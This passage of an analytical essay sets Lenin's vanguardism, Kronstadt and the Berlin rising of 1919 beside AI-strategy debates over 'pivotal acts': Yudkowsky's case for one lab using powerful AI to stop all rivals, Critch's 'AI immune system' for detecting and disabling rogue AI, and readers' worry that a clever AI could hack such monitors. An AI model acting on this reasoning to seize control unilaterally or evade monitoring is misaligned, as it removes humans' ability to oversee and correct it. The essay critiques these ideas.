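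Some details complicate Scott's account. Lih reports that the first party historians, who had worked closely with Lenin, did not treat the pamphlet as the key to his outlook, and that hardly anyone cited it in the party debates of the early 1920s. The textbook that made it the party's ideological foundation appeared under Stalin in 1938. Soviet writers also did not always play down spontaneity. In the preface to his 2026 book (University of Pittsburgh Press), Rabinowitch recalls that for generations Soviet writers described the failed July rising as a spontaneous outbreak that the party had tried to hold back. It was convenient to credit the party with victories and blame the crowd for defeats. The émigrés at his parents' table hated the party but also believed it was a disciplined machine, so the victors were not alone in spreading that legend.

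### From the Assembly to Kronstadt

The Bolsheviks kept power despite losing an election. In November 1917 Russians voted for a Constituent Assembly, which was to design a permanent political system. The Bolsheviks won about 24 per cent of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had the support of most peasants, won about 40 per cent. In Petrograd the Bolsheviks came first with about 45 per cent. The historian Sarah Badcock describes the Assembly's only session in *The Crisis of Revolutionary Power* (2009), a review of Rabinowitch's book on the first year of Bolshevik rule. On 5 January 1918 guards fired on unarmed demonstrators, some of them workers, who supported the Assembly. The delegates met among armed sailors, went home in the early hours, and never met in the palace again. The Bolsheviks had a fair complaint about the ballot, because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split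 after drawing up their lists of candidates, but as Luxemburg pointed out, they could have held a new election.

Scott calls the years up to 1921 a reconquest of Russia, in which the new state fought both the Whites (its armed opponents on the right and in the old officer corps) and the workers and peasants who had taken power locally. He observes that the command structure Lenin set out in 1902 was a "pipe dream" as a description of how revolutions happen, but a fair description of the state that followed. Scott does not show that Lenin's doctrine caused this resemblance.

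Rabinowitch thinks it mostly did not. By his account, the Bolsheviks took office with no plan for governing and reacted to one emergency after another. German troops advanced on Petrograd, food ran short, and cholera struck more than 12,000 people there in 1918. The party's membership in the city fell from about 50,000 in October 1917 to about 6,000 in September 1918, as people left for the new capital, the army and the food detachments, or gave up. The Bolsheviks badly needed the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, their only coalition partners, to help run the country, and Rabinowitch regards the break with them in the summer of 1918 as the start of the one-party dictatorship.

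The party that survived had a different membership. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Communist Party Building* puts the total at no more than 150,000 in August 1919 and perhaps 600,000 by March 1920. Between the beginning of 1918 and early 1920, the share of workers fell from 57 to 44 per cent, as white-collar employees and young peasants from the Red Army took their place.

War and hunger therefore explain a good deal, but some of the repression came too early for war alone to explain it. The Bolsheviks authorised the closing of hostile newspapers two days after taking power and founded the political police in December 1917. They shut the Assembly in January, when there was fighting in the south but large-scale war had not begun. Badcock thinks that Rabinowitch plays down ideology, and cites the historian Igal Halfin, who argues that the Bolsheviks' belief in a single true path predisposed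 them to terror. But Rabinowitch finds that most leading Bolsheviks, who were Marxists too, wanted a socialist coalition in the weeks after October. Lenin got his way by threatening to split the party. A general belief in Marxist science does not explain why he overrode them, though his particular certainty about who understood history might.

The end of the war offers a better test. The last large White army left Crimea in November 1920. In March 1921, sailors at Kronstadt, an island naval base near Petrograd that had been a Bolshevik stronghold in 1917, demanded new soviet elections by secret ballot, and freedom of speech for workers, peasants and the parties of the left. The Red Army stormed the base. That same month, the Tenth Party Congress banned organised factions and gave the Central Committee power to expel its own members. The party's leaders could point to peasant revolts, strikes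 and a ruined economy, so the emergency had not really ended with the White defeat. Yet they responded by relaxing control over trade while tightening control over politics. Hunger might have forced almost any government to relax control over trade, but the party had much more choice about whether to ban factions.

The Bolsheviks said they were taking power to create a society in which working people governed themselves through the soviets. By 1921 they still held power, but they had broken the soviets' independence.

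### Berlin, January 1919

Leninists can reply that Luxemburg's approach failed even to win and hold power. After the German emperor fell in November 1918, the moderate Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert headed the government. Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht helped found the German Communist Party at the turn of the year. On 4 January 1919 the government dismissed Berlin's radical police chief. The next day an enormous crowd came out to support him, and armed groups occupied newspaper offices. That evening several dozen radical leaders, including Liebknecht, formed a committee and resolved to overthrow the government. Hundreds of thousands of strikers filled the streets on 6 January, but the committee talked all day and gave them nothing to do. Troops and volunteer units recaptured the buildings within a week. On 15 January soldiers seized Luxemburg and Liebknecht and killed them.

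Leninists usually infer that spontaneous uprisings fail without organisation. Karl Radek, the Bolshevik envoy in Berlin, urged the German party to break off the fighting and reminded them of the Bolsheviks' retreat in July 1917. Later Leninists argued that Luxemburg should have built a disciplined party years earlier, so that it could have held the crowd back. Zhou similarly faults her for welcoming the initiatives of the masses without considering that someone might mislead them.

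The comparison with July is weaker than it looks, because the Bolshevik leaders could not restrain their own Military Organisation either. Their party recovered because it was well established in the factories and barracks and helped to defeat an attempted right-wing coup in August. The German Communist Party was only about a week old when the Berlin rising began. A committee had decided to seize power and misjudged its support, so the failure in Berlin was not purely one of spontaneity. In December, most delegates to a national congress of workers' and soldiers' councils had voted to hold parliamentary elections, and on 19 January Ebert's party won about 38 per cent of the vote. Luxemburg had written into the Spartacus League's programme that it would take power only with the clear support of most German workers. She thought the attempt to overthrow Ebert was premature, but once the fighting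 began she used her articles to urge the leaders to act more boldly. In her last article she wrote that the leadership had failed and that the masses would have to create a new one.

German Communists later tried Lenin's approach of relying on a disciplined party. In March 1921 the leaders of what was by then a mass party called for an uprising, but few workers joined and the party lost roughly half its members. In October 1923 they planned another with help from Moscow and cancelled it at the last moment, though fighting still broke out in Hamburg. Discipline did not make up for the lack of support either time. The defeat in Berlin does show that a crowd without competent leaders can lose badly, which is a real problem for Luxemburg's belief that defeats teach a movement how to win, and she died before she could apply its lesson.

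## Pivotal acts in AI strategy and the charge of vanguardism

Luxemburg could welcome a movement's mistakes because she expected the movement to survive them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks humanity would not survive a serious mistake with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He has concluded that somebody may have to carry out a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys humanity. People who discuss the idea usually imagine one group doing this with the help of a powerful AI and without asking permission.

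### Why one group might act for everyone

Yudkowsky set out the argument in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes and disputes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that if a sufficiently capable AI had the wrong aims, nobody would be left to correct the next one. He concludes that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, has to work the first time it matters. He also argues that it is not enough for one laboratory to be careful, because others will go ahead anyway. He imagines Facebook's AI researchers destroying the world six months after the careful laboratory succeeds, or an open-source group doing it a year later if somebody stops Facebook.

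So the careful laboratory has to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI. In a more detailed version, self-replicating microscopic machines spread through the open air and melt only those chips. He does not recommend this, because keeping such machines under control would take a vast amount of alignment work. He says he has a different act in mind, which is just as far outside respectable opinion. He uses the GPU example to show how powerful an adequate act would need to be and how shocking it would be.

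He also denies that there is a milder option. A language model that posted sound scientific arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it would not stop any developer. Anything that could stop all of them would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. The laboratory would therefore have to trust its own AI with enormous power to prevent others from doing the same.

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act depends on his being right both that early failures would not be survivable and that governments could not restrain the other developers by ordinary means. If developers and governments could survive serious early failures and learn from them, or if ordinary restraints worked, there would be much less reason for anyone to act alone.

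### MIRI's changing plans

MIRI once hoped to do much more than prevent a disaster. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act on it. He meant this proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, to keep the programmers from imposing their own values, though the AI would have relied on people's idealised wishes without asking the people themselves. Yudkowsky later turned to a more modest goal, an AI that would do one limited task, enough for a pivotal act. A single task is easier to specify than everything humanity might ideally want, and the larger goal could wait until the danger had passed.

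In MIRI's early years, a small independent group could imagine building such an AI itself, because people at MIRI tended to see AGI as an engineering problem that a few clever programmers might solve. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, divides the field's history into three waves in his 2025 talk *How to change a changing world*, and MIRI belongs to the first. During the 2010s it became clear that progress depended on huge amounts of computing power. DeepMind got this from Google, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon, and a group without such a backer had little chance of being the first to build AGI.

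Since 2024 MIRI has put public advocacy and policy ahead of technical research, and it now wants governments to agree on an international halt. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A treaty is very different from a secret project, but it would still need to be backed by force. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre if its operators broke the rules.

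### Critch's objections and the pivotal process

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course and that no weak act would be enough. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks the power required is so great that nobody should encourage a single institution to seek it.

Critch objects that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory intends to burn the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will try harder to reach AGI first so that they can carry out a pivotal act of their own. This speeds up the race the plan was supposed to end. The laboratory also needs staff who are prepared to violate property law and national borders for the greater good. Critch points out that a chief executive would find such employees unnerving, because they might have their own idea of the greater good and slip out with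 the AI on a thumb drive to use it against the company. In 2022, he was glad that no successful AGI laboratory was organised around carrying out a pivotal act by itself.

Scholars of international relations have since studied the fear of being left behind. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments might worry that the United States would get powerful AI well before they did and use it to threaten their countries' survival. This fear could grow even while it remained very uncertain whether AI could give anyone that much power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements that would encourage it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. These claims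 concern national or corporate power, whereas a group planning a pivotal act might want only to prevent extinction. But its rivals would have no good way to tell the difference, and that is enough for Critch's argument about racing to apply.

Critch proposes an alternative he calls a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions bring about the same safety over time. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because it would alarm fewer people. He admits that it involves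 a great many coordination problems and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the pulse emitters and watch every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused to be monitored, and whether drones would kill the leaders who objected. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be, and that Critch's plan seemed less frightening only because it was vaguer. Other readers worried that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it, and that a false alarm might lead a system based in the United States to attack a building in China.

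Critch had said he was setting aside whether the immune system would work, since his subject was how to bring such an outcome about. Yudkowsky still identifies a real gap with his questions. A coalition of states can coerce people who never agreed to its plans, much as a single laboratory can. But Yudkowsky does not answer the points about racing and recruitment. A coalition also has members who can object, withhold their part or leave, whereas a laboratory acting in secret answers to nobody outside it.

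Another critic, writing on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, would rather drop the term altogether. The critic thinks it draws an artificial line between a few actions that count and the rest, and that it encourages people to look for something heroic to do, although people who make complex systems safer mostly do so without heroics.

### Consent and values

People who object to pivotal acts often conflate two complaints, that the group acts without the consent of those it affects and that it imposes its own values on them. A group that melted the world's GPUs and then left humanity to decide its own future would have destroyed other people's property without their consent, but imposed little beyond a ban on AI. An elected government, by contrast, might have its voters' full approval to build an AI that held all later generations to that electorate's values.

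Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, treated the two complaints differently in his 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration ought to manage the arrival of AGI, but he saw none, so he accepted action without consent as a regrettable necessity. The job of preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. But he thought it would be wrong for a small group to impose its values by deciding how the future goes, and that it should do what is needed to end the danger and leave the larger questions to humanity as a whole.

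This may be hard to keep up in practice. Factories can make new chips, so someone would have to keep stopping people from building AI after the first act. They would also have to decide, partly on the basis of values, which research was harmless and when the danger was over. Luxemburg distrusted "provisional" power for a related reason, and the Bolsheviks tightened their political control after the main White armies had lost. Soares can fairly answer that if the alternative is extinction, a temporary authority that might not step down is still the better risk. The strength of that answer depends on the case for expecting extinction, which most people whom the act would affect have never been asked to judge.

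### Comparisons with Lenin and with Scott's planners

No published work on AI strategy appears to use Scott's chapter on Lenin and Luxemburg. Some critics compare people in AI to Russian revolutionaries without relying on Scott, and others use Scott's general argument about planners without discussing Lenin.

The most direct comparison comes from a LessWrong discussion about whether AI researchers resemble Leninists. Its author argued that both groups see themselves as a vanguard, have a utopian vision, and dismiss criticism because they believe history is heading their way regardless. One reader answered that likening people to a bad group is a poor argument, because a critic can object directly to the shared trait if it is bad. The reader identified that trait as paternalism, which Leninists share with health charities, civil engineers and parents, and agreed that it needs a strong justification,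 especially when it overrides what people want instead of helping them to get it. The author replied that the other paternalists have a socially accepted legitimacy that Leninists and AI researchers lack. Someone else asked whether rationalism, the movement that grew up around LessWrong, was comparable, since its debates tend to dwell on the public's inability to reach the right conclusion, even when people clearly oppose AI development.

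The reader who objected to the form of the argument was right, because a resemblance to Lenin matters only if the shared traits helped cause what went wrong in Russia, and historians disagree about how much they did. The comparison is also aimed at AI researchers in general, most of whom are not planning a pivotal act.

*The Possessed Machines*, an anonymous essay that circulated in early 2026, criticises pivotal acts by drawing on Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, about a revolutionary circle in a Russian provincial town. One member, Shigalyov, has designed a system for organising society and admits that he started from unlimited freedom and arrived at unlimited despotism. The essay treats the pivotal act as a modern version of his system, because it starts from a wish to protect humanity and ends with one body controlling all AI development. A reply on LessWrong, *Problems with “The Possessed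 Machines”*, objects that this refutes nothing, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, which the essay does not identify. The reply also doubts the anonymous author's claim to have worked at an AI laboratory, partly because an outsider could have known everything in the essay.

A commenter defended the essay's method. Anyone shown a proof that one equals zero can be sure it contains a mistake before finding it, and a monstrous moral conclusion might justify the same confidence. This is reasonable up to a point, but rejecting the proof doesn't require accepting something worse, whereas defenders of the pivotal act say that the alternative to their conclusion is everyone's death. A reader who takes that claim seriously will want to know which premise is wrong, and Critch's two objections help with that more than Dostoevsky does.

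Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, drew on Scott to criticize technocrats in a 2019 essay. He argued that experts who design formal systems without involving the public leave out what ordinary people know, and then fail to hear about the damage. His targets included the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where much of the early concern about AI began. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the best-known rationalist blogger, replied in 2021 that planners have had successes as well as disasters. Alexander had enjoyed Scott's book, and his *Book Review* (2017) opens with its first example, the Prussian foresters who replaced mixed woodland with a grid of identical Norway spruces to make the trees easy to count and cut. The first generation of spruces grew well, but according to Scott, later ones sickened because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil healthy.

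If planning sometimes works, we cannot tell which plans to reject from a general suspicion of planners. Martin Sustrik develops this point in his 2026 review, *James C Scott Seeing Like a State*, noting that most of the roughly eight billion people alive today eat the products of scientific agriculture, which came from the same top-down impulse as Soviet collectivisation. He also thinks Scott overlooks how tiring it is to live by metis. In one of his examples, a tropical farming family knows which crops to plant side by side, but two failed crops can still leave the children hungry, and the parents hope those children will get government jobs. In another, an engineer restarts a failing database on instinct, then proposes an automatic check and assigns a developer to build it so that she will have to guess less often. Sustrik thinks planners and the people they plan for often want the same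 predictability, and that politics determines whether the result is a famine or a Green Revolution. One commenter replied that standardisation is not the same as high modernism, and that the spruce forests stopped being predictable once they began to die.

Sustrik rightly complains that Scott says little about high modernism in places without an authoritarian state or a helpless society. But Sustrik's defence of planning does little to support a pivotal act. If politics decides whether a plan turns out well, the worst case is a planner whom nobody can resist, and a group able to stop every AI project on earth would be close to that. The argument from metis, however, applies only weakly to the act itself, because melting chips requires far less local knowledge than running a farm or a city. It applies more strongly to whatever the group did afterwards, and more strongly still to an AI that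 arranged the whole future on humanity's behalf.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Scott more constructively, citing his account of metis to argue that the state alone is not enough to govern AI and that spreading decisions across many overlapping bodies can succeed where a single planning centre cannot. This approach resembles Critch's pivotal process, although Critch bases his case on fear and rivalry rather than local knowledge.

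### Institutions and public support

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued in 2025 that looking for a decisive moment is a mistake. People in the field constantly ask one another for their "timelines", meaning how soon they expect AGI, as if humanity will either secure or lose its future at some critical point. Casper thinks that great changes usually come as a series of developments that test how well a society adapts, so safety depends on lasting, unglamorous work on institutions. Yudkowsky would say that AGI is the exception. Historical examples do not settle the disagreement, because a long process can contain short periods that matter a great deal. Nobody planned the Russian revolution, but a few days in October 1917 may have decided who ruled afterwards.

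Lasting institutions need public support, which the AI safety field was slow to seek. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) responds to a violent attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, as did AI safety insiders generally, while some opponents of AI outside the field celebrated it. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable once a small technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition, though one attacker is weak evidence for this. Still, people who have heard that AI may kill everyone but have no organised way to act on it are poorly placed to take part in anything like a pivotal process.
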